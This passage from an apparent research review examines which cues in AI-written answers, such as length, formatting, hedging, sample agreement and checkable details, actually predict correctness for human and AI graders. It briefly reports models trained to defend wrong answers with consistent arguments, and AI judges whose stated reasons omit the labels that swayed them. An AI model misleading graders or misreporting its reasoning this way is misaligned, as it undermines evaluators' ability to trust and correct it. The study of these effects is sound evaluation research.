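Without direct measurements, we don't know whether headings and lists signal a correct answer. Numbered steps may still be worth asking for because they make claims easier to find and test, but they don't justify a higher score before graders have tested those claims.

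### Coherence and storytelling

People often judge an account by whether it fits together, and a model that invents details is free to choose ones that fit. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, proposed that invented content is therefore more story-like than accurate content. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as containing a story or not, then used its output as a score from 0 to 1 for responses in three collections of dialogue. The last column below is calculated from their averages and spreads, assuming normal distributions. It gives the probability that a random invented response is more story-like than a random accurate one:

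| Collection | Writers of the invented responses | Average score, invented | Average score, accurate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and early language models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.53 |

The two clearer differences come from collections written wholly or partly by people. In HaluEval, where a more modern model, ChatGPT, wrote the invented responses, story-likeness hardly separates them from the accurate ones. Even that small gap could reflect style, because ChatGPT didn't write the accurate responses. In FaithDial, the accurate group includes generic and uncooperative replies, which have little room for a story and so lower the group's average story-likeness.

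Sui and colleagues also describe invented text as more coherent, but their published analysis doesn't directly compare the coherence of invented and accurate responses. They found that more story-like responses score higher on an automatic measure of coherence, but the relationship is extremely weak. The pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a model explains, is 0.004 across 65,287 responses, where 0 means the model explains nothing. With that many responses, even a trivial association can be statistically significant.

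Follow-up work on newer models appears to be scarce, and short conversational replies differ greatly from a two-page expert answer. The study gives graders no good reason to suspect an answer because it reads like a story, or to trust one because it is coherent. A contradiction means that at least one claim is wrong, but consistent claims can all be false. For example, the models that Wen and colleagues trained defended wrong answers with consistent arguments.

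## Cues that can still separate right answers from wrong ones

A cue should still signal correctness if a model can rarely produce it without getting the answer right, but not if style alone can produce it. Agreement between a model's separate attempts should therefore be a fairly good cue, and cautious wording a poor one. Tests support both predictions, except that agreement fails badly when a model makes the same mistake every time.

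### Agreement between separate attempts

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may correctly name KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly name KRAS G12D on the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls answers that are wrong and arbitrary in this way "confabulations" and introduces a measure to detect them.

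Their method has the model answer a question ten times. Software then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The last step scores how widely the answers are spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, gives a simple version based on counts:

H = −Σ p_k·ln(p_k)

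Here p_k is the share of answers in group k. H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.61 if seven name one protein and three name another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The software can group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so flagged a correct date.

Agreement is evidence of correctness because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each attempt, independently, and two wrong attempts give the same wrong answer with probability c. If two attempts agree, the chance that they are right is

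p² / (p² + (1 − p)²·c)

If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6) and two wrong attempts have a 5% chance of matching (c = 0.05), an answer that both attempts share is right 98% of the time. That falls to 82% when c = 0.5, and to 69% when the model always makes the same mistake (c = 1).

Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.79 for predicting mistakes across 30 combinations of tasks and models. A similar score based on exact wording rather than meaning reached 0.69. They tested early open models, such as Llama 2, and newer models that reason at length before answering might behave differently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* tested this by switching reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised c in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems.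 But on the same problems the AUC of agreement fell only from 0.95 to 0.92, and agreement remained the strongest single signal of correctness in the study.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a weaker link between a model's agreement with itself and correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course ran GPT-4.1 family models 50 times per question on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The share of attempts that gave the most common answer had a correlation of 0.20 to 0.59 with that answer being right, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.6 to 0.85. In 77% of the science results for GPT-4.1, the model gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

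Part of that agreement came from the multiple-choice format, because models favour some option positions over others. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%. Some questions may also have had faulty answer keys. But the pattern isn't limited to one old model. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed with each other at least 80% of the time on 88% of the questions, and it was wrong on 36% of those.

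### Mistakes that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. If every attempt repeats the same mistake, the entropy H is 0, the lowest possible score, so the wrong answer looks at least as safe as any correct one.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had four models answer trivia and science questions, sampled 15 further answers to each, and separated the errors a model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected varying errors with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, but for repeated errors its AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is near chance or worse. In larger models, varying errors were much rarer, while repeated errors were about as common or slightly more so. If that trend continues,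 disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes.

A second model can help tell right answers from wrong ones if it makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated an error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. But on the multiple-choice part of the Colombian law benchmark, Manrique and colleagues found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

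The two studies differ partly because multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, and partly because Tan and colleagues counted only errors that both models repeated consistently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. A grader who wants a second opinion should prefer a model from another developer, though two strong models may still make the same mistake. Models with access to sources can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026), 34 models answered 169 radiology questions with and without retrieved material. The material increased agreement on 106 questions, but the majority was wrong on 11 of them.

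Long answers such as biographies need an extra step, because two correct ones may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether fresh answers to those questions agreed. It may be important to sample whole new answers rather than continuations of the old one. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for invented claims that directly followed another invented claim than for the first in a run. His explanation is that a model builds on its own earlier invention and soon stops showing uncertainty about it. The test covered only small open models.

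The pharmacologist can check agreement with little effort if someone else runs the model. Software can extract the recommended doses from ten two-page answers and show her where they differ, so she doesn't have to read the answers herself. She still has to work out which dose is right. If she receives only the finished text and can't query the model that wrote it, she can't use this cue directly.

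### How people use conflicting answers

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems and could change their own. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams switched 82% of the time. When the systems disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even when one was correct. Agreement could also mislead teams. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases across the tournament, but in more than 10% of cases when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. If one system repeated a team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

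The players did get better at picking the correct system when the two disagreed, going from 27% to 75% over the tournament, but they saw how often each system was right as they played. Graders who seldom learn the right answer wouldn't have that advantage.

Simply displaying alternatives has helped less in other experiments. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested interfaces that broke an AI system's advice down by the type of data behind it. With one interface, participants trusted the advice more than with another but were no better at telling right from wrong. They followed correct advice more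 often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

One participant in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) became more confident in a model's reasoning because its several responses had a consistent format. But answers with the same format can still disagree on substance, such as the dose of a drug. Giving graders a list of the claims on which the answers conflict would probably be safer than showing them the answers side by side.

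### Contradictions and steps that fail when redone

A contradiction exposes an error, as when an answer gives a creatinine clearance of 40 ml per minute on the first page and 55 on the second, but many wrong answers contain no contradictions. Of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers used in an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 contained contradictions.

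Twelve explanations are too few for a reliable rate, but they can illustrate the arithmetic. If a quarter of wrong answers contradict themselves and no right answers do, the AUC is only 0.625, even though every contradiction identifies a wrong answer. If 80% of answers are right, finding no contradiction raises the chance that an answer is right to 84%. In practice, a right conclusion can also come with a contradictory explanation, so graders do better to treat a contradiction as a reason to check the conclusion than as proof that it is wrong.

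In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants relied less on inconsistent responses than on consistent ones. A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, links noticeable inconsistencies to lower reliance on incorrect responses. Contradictions two pages apart are harder to notice than those in a short explanation, but a grader can look for them with little effort by following one important number through the whole answer.

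Redoing a step can expose an error even when the text is consistent. One question in the trivia tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI system explained the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the answer is element 7, nitrogen. A reader who judges only whether the method sounds right will miss the mistake.

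Gor and colleagues also compared features of the AI systems' explanations. A language model's rating of how coherent the reasoning was predicted whether an answer was correct with 72% accuracy, and its rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question did so with 76% accuracy. Always assuming that the AI was correct would have been right about 59% of the time. The players' choices were more closely related to quotations and similarity of wording than to these ratings. Readers may be less able to predict correctness from the text alone, because the model that produced the ratings may have known some of the answers.

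A quick test of a formula can be cheaper than redoing the whole calculation. Suppose a question asks for the concentration of a drug in the blood after a five-hour infusion at R = 20 mg per hour. The drug spreads evenly through a volume V of 40 litres, and the body clears CL = 4 litres per hour. Two answers have the same length, terms and headings, and each derives a formula in numbered steps:

Answer A: C = (R/CL)·(1 − e^(−CL·t/V)) = 2.0 mg per litre

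Answer B: C = (R/CL)·(1 − e^(−V·t/CL)) = 5.0 mg per litre

Both formulas look plausible. Each gives zero at the start and levels off at 5 mg per litre, but answer B has inverted a fraction in the exponent.

Checking the units shows that answer B's formula can't be right. An exponent must be a pure number, but B's exponent, V·t/CL, has units of hours squared. CL·t/V is a pure number, because litres per hour times hours divided by litres leaves no unit.

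A grader can also find the same error without algebra by checking a limiting case. If the body cleared none of the drug, the patient would have 100 mg in 40 litres after five hours, or 2.5 mg per litre. Clearance can only lower that concentration, so 5.0 mg per litre is impossible.

Each check takes less than a minute, but passing both doesn't prove an answer right. An answer that used answer A's formula with a volume of 60 litres would get 1.4 mg per litre and pass both.

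### Details that can be checked

"A trial of 412 patients supported halving the dose" sounds better informed than "studies support a lower dose", but a model can write either sentence just as easily, so the detail is a surface cue. The advantage of the specific sentence is that a content check can show it to be wrong, by finding that the trial doesn't exist, didn't enroll 412 patients or didn't support halving the dose.

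*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) had a language model write model cards, which are documents that describe AI models, with references to the files it used. In the 21 cards that contained errors, 60% of the incorrect information didn't match the source the card cited, so a reader who opened the cited files could have caught most of the errors. That figure doesn't show how often a cited detail is wrong, and comparing a card with its source can't catch a mistake that is already in the source. Invented citations are easier to catch, because there is no source to open.

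References can also make readers trust an answer more, even if they never open them. Blanchard and colleagues report that citing sources reduces reliance on incorrect responses, which they attribute to answers being easier to check. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong responses, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Yet the trivia players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations. Graders should therefore raise an accuracy score for a quotation or reference only after comparing it with the original.

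### Cautious wording

Hedges such as "might" and "I think" are a real but weak warning that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key piece of information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. About 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, so the absence of a hedge lowered the chance of an error by only about four points. The researchers had told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

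Hedges can be more informative when a system states its certainty as part of its design. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a method for handling conflicts between what a model knows and what a document states. Answers include an "as far as I know" claim, and its accuracy varied with the wording:

| Wording of the claim | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% | 70.9% |
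| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such words | 58.7% | 61.1% |

For both models, accuracy rose with each of the three levels of certainty. But Qwen used none of the words that mark these levels in about two thirds of its answers, so a grader often could not have used this cue.

Counting hedges in a model's working can also mislead. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the number of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted correctness on mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.807 for one model. With length controlled for, the AUC fell to 0.474, about chance. Long attempts contained more hedges and more errors, so the hedge count did not help predict correctness beyond what length already showed.

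The amount of hedging also differs between systems. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to 11,000 real search queries. Tentative words made up 2.5% of the text from GPT-4o-mini without web search, 1.5% with web search and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. Words of certainty followed the same order, at 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5%, so the search-based answers sounded flatter rather than more emphatic.

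Huang and colleagues didn't test whether hedged answers were wrong more often. A search-based system may hedge less because it has found good sources, or because it repeats a cautious source's claims without the caution. So a grader who has learned that one system's unhedged claims are usually correct can't assume the same of another system. Graders can notice hedges without spending extra time, but they need to estimate how well hedging predicts errors separately for each system.

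### The difficulty of the question

A grader can judge the risk of error from the question before reading the answer. Models can't weaken this cue by changing their style, because it comes from the question. Sadi and colleagues found that models missed 57.4% of specialist questions and 34.0% of general ones, with a gap of 21 to 25 points in every model. Specialist knowledge explains only part of this gap, since about half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which can be harder for a model than obscure facts.

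Missing information in the question was another warning sign. When the researchers removed a key reference, for example by asking about "this chief" without naming him, the share of wrong answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, only 5.7% of their responses stated an assumption or mentioned missing information. A pharmacologist who notices that a question omits the patient's weight can check what the answer assumed at the step that needs it.

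A question's difficulty can help a grader decide which answers to check more closely. It can't help her choose between two answers to the same question, and it shouldn't lower an answer's score, because a correct answer to a hard question is still correct.

### Where to spend checking time

The most reliable cues require someone to test what an answer states. A grader with unlimited time could test every claim and ignore everything else, but the pharmacologist has fifteen minutes for forty claims, and cues can help her choose which to test.

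Even weak cues can help find wrong answers. In Sadi and colleagues' data, checking 100 answers at random would find about 44 wrong ones, compared with about 57 for 100 answers to specialist questions and 64 for 100 hedged answers. Ding found a similar use for agreement. Sampling only until a consensus appeared took 60% fewer attempts than always taking 50, with no increase in errors. So even when agreement is too weak to justify trusting an answer, it can still help in deciding where more work is needed.

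Within one answer, a rough priority for each claim is

(chance that it is wrong) × (marks lost if it is wrong) / (minutes needed to check it)

Suppose a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error would lose 20 marks, and recomputing the dose takes four minutes. Its priority is 0.5 marks per minute. A trial date that is three times as likely to be wrong, but is worth one mark and takes three minutes to look up, has a priority of only 0.1. Disagreement between samples, missing information or a contradiction would raise the estimated chance of error, while a unit check or a link to the source would reduce the time needed to check.

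A grader who checks only where these warnings appear will miss the mistakes that a model repeats fluently on every attempt. She should therefore also spend some time checking claims that raised no suspicion, especially those that could harm the patient if wrong.

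## Measuring which cues graders reward

An analyst can code the cues in a set of answers, then use the graders' existing scores to work out which cues they reward.

### Recovering weights from scores

The analyst fits the lens model's second regression, which predicts scores from cues. If there are several answers to each question, it is best to compare only answers to the same question:

Y_s = α_q + β_s1·X_1 + … + β_sk·X_k + ε_s

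Here α_q is a separate baseline for each question, so a hard question that lowers every score doesn't distort the weights. If the analyst divides each cue by its standard deviation, each weight β is the change in points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that cue, with the other recorded cues held fixed.

A positive weight doesn't prove that graders reward the cue itself. Suppose half the answers are right, and right answers average 400 words while wrong ones average 300, with a standard deviation of 100 words within each group. A grader checks every answer perfectly, gives 8 points to the right ones and 4 to the wrong ones, and never notices length. The regression will still give length a positive weight of 0.8 points per extra 100 words, because longer answers are more often right.

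The analyst can fix this by adding correctness to the regression as another predictor. In this example, the weight on length then falls to zero. The lens model equation uses the weights estimated without this term, but an analyst who wants to know whether graders reward length itself needs the weights estimated with it. The correction depends on how well the analyst records correctness. If the analyst records only "right" or "wrong" but the grader gives partial credit, some of that credit will still show up as a weight on length.

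An experiment avoids the problem by changing one cue and leaving the content alone. Steyvers and colleagues did this when they had a model explain the same answer at different lengths. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a benchmark that measures how language models use evidence, follows the same principle. For instance, it can swap the track records of two sources and measure how much the model's choice changes. Experiments take more work than a regression on old scores, and it is hard to rewrite an answer without changing its content.

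### Why asking graders is not enough

Asking graders what they reward, or reading the rubric, is easier than studying their decisions but less reliable. Weller and Barkett cite research that compared organizations' guidelines with practitioners' decisions and found that the two weighted criteria differently. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested AI judges by adding superficial information to pairs of answers, such as a label for an answer's source or recency. The judges often changed their verdicts and gave reasons that didn't mention the label.

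*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compares what people say they value with what they reward on a much larger scale, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important it was to them that AI responses be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held several conversations, and in each one up to four models answered the same opening message. Participants scored every answer from 1 to 100, giving scores for 29,347 responses from 21 models.

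The researchers computed twelve features from each response. Seven were text proxies for the attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", the proxy was the frequency of numbers and capitalized words, and for "helpful and relevant" it was similarity in meaning to the participant's message. The survey had not asked about the other five features, which included length and formatting. The regression gave each conversation, model and position on the screen its own baseline. These are some of the weights:

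| Feature | Survey attribute it stands for | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, but this is modest compared with the typical gap of 52 points between a participant's highest and lowest scores in one conversation. The baselines alone explained 19.5% of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raised this to 22.6%, while instead adding the five features that participants weren't asked about raised it to 23.1%. Participants still preferred longer responses when they compared two from the same model later in a conversation, although the weight was only 1.84 points.

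Participants who said an attribute mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to its text proxy (the change was 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). The reason may be poor proxies rather than poor self-knowledge. The proxy for factuality, a count of numbers and capitalized words, had almost no relation to how factual participants thought a response was. When the researchers instead measured each attribute by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the response, stated priorities did predict scores. People who cared more about factuality gave relatively higher scores to models that others found factual.

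Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, and of the twelve features, length was most closely associated with that impression. A person can therefore truthfully say that she rewards accuracy while her scores rise with word count, because she takes length as a sign of accuracy. Asking people for their reasons doesn't reveal the effect of length, because participants' reasons for choosing a response closely matched the qualities they perceived in it and had little to do with the features the researchers measured.

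Participants' specific comments predicted how much weight they gave length, but their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not. After each conversation, participants could write free-text feedback, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. A difference of one standard deviation in these requests went with a difference of 0.78 points in the weight on length, or 0.68 points when only earlier conversations were used. The link may be stronger than these figures suggest, since the software that searched the feedback found only about a fifth of the requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms.

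Asking graders "Would you have given this more marks if it were longer?" is probably better than asking "How important is accuracy to you?" This is an extrapolation, because the participants volunteered their comments and nobody asked them directly about length.

Estimating one grader's weights takes far more scores than estimating a group's. The average weight on length was 0.23, and individual weights had a standard deviation of 0.17, so if they follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to identify these people. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the twelve weights separately in each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. By the sample-size formula for correlations, distinguishing a weight of 0.23 from zero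 takes about 150 scored answers from one grader, and about five times as many if the cue correlates at 0.9 with another cue in the regression.

### When cues share the credit

Overlap between cues is easiest to see in a larger set of votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a website run by the French government where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. They used a standard model for paired contests with terms added for style:

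P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f·Δ_f)

β_A and β_B are the general strengths of the two models, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature f, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Because each model has its own strength, the style weights don't simply reflect that popular models happen to use more bold text.

The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature. (The last column leaves out about 10,000 votes, mostly because some language measures were missing.)

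| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Lexical diversity | | | +16.8% |

Lexical diversity here is the share of distinct words within a moving 50-word window, a measure that hardly depends on an answer's length. None of these weights is large. Between two evenly matched models, 16.8% higher odds raise one model's chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

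A study that coded only lists would conclude that voters like lists. When the regression includes all the measured features, the weight on lists is too small to distinguish from zero, because answers with lists also tend to be long and contain bold text. Adding another feature could change the weights in the last column too. Bold text and lexical diversity kept the most stable weights as the researchers changed the model.

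A single weight can also miss variation across answers and conversations. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds after the first exchange but only 3.1% in conversations that had continued, while the figure for lexical diversity hardly changed. Voters may rely less on layout when they have more information. But they also chose which conversations to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

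Compar:IA's public ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default, and a grading program could similarly subtract the estimated bonus for length from every score. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that such an adjustment can remove real quality, because a longer answer may be more complete and a better model may organize its answers more clearly. If form were only a source of bias, adjusting for it should bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with one broad index of capability was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement, even though the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

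The votes can't show how much of the bonus for length was deserved, because nobody established which answers were correct. The same is true of PRISM. In a grading study where the correct answers are known, the analyst can control for correctness while keeping length as a variable, which avoids penalizing long answers for being right.

Most of these raters were not experts either. PRISM recruited crowdworkers, Compar:IA is open to anyone, and both asked people which answers they preferred, not which were correct. Within PRISM, people who used language models more did not score answers any more consistently with their stated priorities, but being familiar with chatbots doesn't make someone an expert in a subject.

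An AI judge also can't serve as a neutral standard for finding human raters' biases. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six AI judges with human voters on about 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a similar website. All six gave less credit than people did for length and more for bold text. The researchers found no significant differences on technical questions, but they had fewer votes for that subset, which made differences harder to detect. Still, the way an AI judge weighs these features can be kept the same for years, unlike the way a person does.

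### Whether experts adjust without being told

*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) uses a fixed AI judge to test whether expert reviewers changed what they reward once AI made elaborate prose easy to produce. It covers 32,638 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR from 2018 to 2025, along with 124,615 reviews. The reviewers were researchers in the field, and nobody told them to discount vocabulary.

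If the reviewers' weight on complex words falls from one year to the next, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed. To separate these explanations, Zheng added 81,850 reviews of the same conference's papers that other researchers had generated between February and April 2025, all with one family of models and one prompt. This machine reviewer applied the same standard to a paper from 2018 as to one from 2025, so a change in its weights should reflect a change in the papers.

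Zheng measured three cues in each paper's abstract. The first was the amount of long words (three or more syllables) from general vocabulary, and the second was the amount of long words from a list of technical terms in the field, or domain jargon. The third was how much sentence length varied. The weights below are in standard deviations of score per standard deviation of the cue, compared with other papers from the same year and with the other cues and the abstract's length held constant:

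| Year | General vocabulary, human | General vocabulary, machine | Domain jargon, human | Sentence-length variability, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 | +0.083 | +0.043 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 | +0.017 | +0.033 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 | +0.044 | +0.052 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 | +0.059 | +0.033 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 | +0.050 | +0.043 |
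| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 | +0.002 | +0.050 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 | −0.013 | +0.030 |

The weight human reviewers gave to complex general vocabulary fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the machine reviewer's weight began and ended near +0.08. The human weight on jargon also fell, but the human weight on sentence-length variability, which the machine reviewer never rewarded, did not.

Comparing only the first and last years exaggerates the fall, because 2018 had only 922 papers and its estimate is imprecise. A safer comparison pools 2018 to 2020 and 2023 to 2025. Between those periods, the weight of general vocabulary in human scores fell from about 0.05 to about zero. The weight was never large, and even in 2018 the regression on the cues explained only 2% of the variation in human scores.

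Zheng's method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the human weight and subtracts the change in the machine's weight over the same period. With the pooled years:

| Cue | Change, human | Change, machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General vocabulary | −0.049 | −0.008 | −0.041 |
| Domain jargon | −0.043 | +0.008 | −0.052 |
| Sentence-length variability | +0.015 | +0.013 | +0.001 |

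Zheng's main test uses all eight years and estimates how fast the human and machine weights diverged. The human weight fell relative to the machine's by 0.0100 a year for general vocabulary and 0.0098 for jargon, both more than chance would easily produce. The figure for sentence-length variability was 0.0005.

The decline in human weights is specific to complex vocabulary and jargon. To check for a general drift towards zero, for example from noisier reviews as the conference grew, Zheng made 40 lists of random, moderately common words and treated each as if it were the cue of interest. The results centred on zero, and none was as large as those for complex vocabulary and jargon. Shuffling the years 30 times also never produced so large an effect.

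The placebo lists can't rule out another explanation for the fall in the human weight on ornate vocabulary. In recent years, more of the papers with ornate abstracts may have contained weak science, which human reviewers noticed and the machine reviewer didn't. The human weight would then have fallen even if reviewers' attitude to vocabulary hadn't changed. This possibility is hard to dismiss because Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex wording went with lower ratings in AI-assisted papers. ICLR reviewers also scored soundness separately in 2024 and 2025, and they gave slightly lower scores to papers with more complex general vocabulary (−0.042, after controlling for the number of authors), which may reflect either the wording or the science.

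The timing also fits poorly with the idea that reviewers learned to distrust AI prose by reading a lot of it. Their weight on general vocabulary was already near zero in the 2023 round, when the papers under review had been written before ChatGPT came out. The average complexity of abstracts jumped only in the 2024 round. Zheng dates the 2023 reviews to after ChatGPT's release and suggests that reviewers changed before the papers did. But the weight had been just as low in 2020. Zheng found no significant decline between 2018 and 2021, but the estimated decline for those years, 0.0129 a year, is at least as large as the estimate for the whole period, only less precise. Reviewers may have started to value long words less before AI had any influence.

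The cues come only from abstracts, while reviewers and the machine read whole papers. Zheng considered several ways to get the full texts but found them either too slow or skewed towards accepted papers. The public abstracts included revisions made after review, and 72% of those for papers submitted in 2021 had changed. Restoring the submitted versions made the decline slightly steeper, although for 2024 the earliest available text dates from after the discussion with reviewers.

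All the evidence comes from one conference, ICLR, and none of it shows whether reviewers judged any paper correctly. The reviewers also have weeks to read a paper, while the pharmacologist has fifteen minutes. She is more tempted to rely on vocabulary, so even if the reviewers did adjust, she might not.

Zheng also withdrew seven findings that had looked convincing at first, and some of them show how measuring cues can go wrong. Numbers in the abstract seemed to raise scores, but the software was counting the digits in names such as GPT-4o. Reviewers seemed to penalize promotional language, but 72% of the word list used to measure it was ordinary vocabulary. Complex vocabulary seemed to have started to lower overall scores, but the effect disappeared once the regression included the other cues.

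Measuring agreement between graders would not have revealed these differences in weights. The machine's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.245, not far below the usual agreement between human reviewers, even though the machine still rewarded vocabulary that reviewers had stopped rewarding. A company that trains an AI judge on old human scores could reproduce outdated weights without noticing.

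### When the weights point the wrong way

The studies of human raters measured cue use but didn't establish which answers or papers were right, so they can't be used to calculate matching (G). Laubrock could calculate it for the language models that judged whether chat messages came from students or an AI, because he knew the source of each message.

Like Qwen3, the smaller Gemma 3 model (−0.49), the larger one (−0.58) and Apertus (−0.57) had negative matching after post-training, while OLMo 2 had positive matching (+0.37). The larger Gemma model's mistaken reliance on long words developed during post-training, when the correlation between average word length and its judgments rose from −0.04 to +0.24.

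A judge gains nothing from the cues when matching (G) is zero, and would do better to ignore them when it is negative. With Laubrock's cross-validated R_e of 0.40, a consistency of R_s = 0.60 (an invented figure) and G = −0.58, the first term of the lens model equation is −0.58 × 0.40 × 0.60 = −0.14. Ignoring the cues would bring this to zero, and reversing every cue-based judgment would make it +0.14. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain a negative value, because a constant bias leaves correlations unchanged.

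The models' internal activity contained the information needed to judge correctly. Simple classifiers that Laubrock trained on this activity weighted the cues in the right direction for every model, with matching between 0.69 and 0.78. This is partly because he trained them on the correct labels, but it also shows that the models encoded the cues and then used them wrongly. After about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles, OLMo 2 became better at recognizing AI authorship in newspaper articles and textbook summaries. However, its judgments of the chat messages were then reversed, like those of the word-frequency classifier that Laubrock had trained on news.

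Laubrock's second task, telling genuine hotel reviews from invented ones, is closer to a grader's problem. After post-training, all the models he analysed in this way treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length had almost no validity (0.03). They gave no weight to the rate of first-person pronouns, which was the most valid single cue, with an absolute correlation of 0.33 with the truth. Matching was positive in this task. Post-training lowered it from 0.83 to 0.26 in the smaller Gemma model but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3.

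These were small models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In most of the authorship tests, they gave nearly every text the same answer, so the analysis relies on how strongly they favored that answer.

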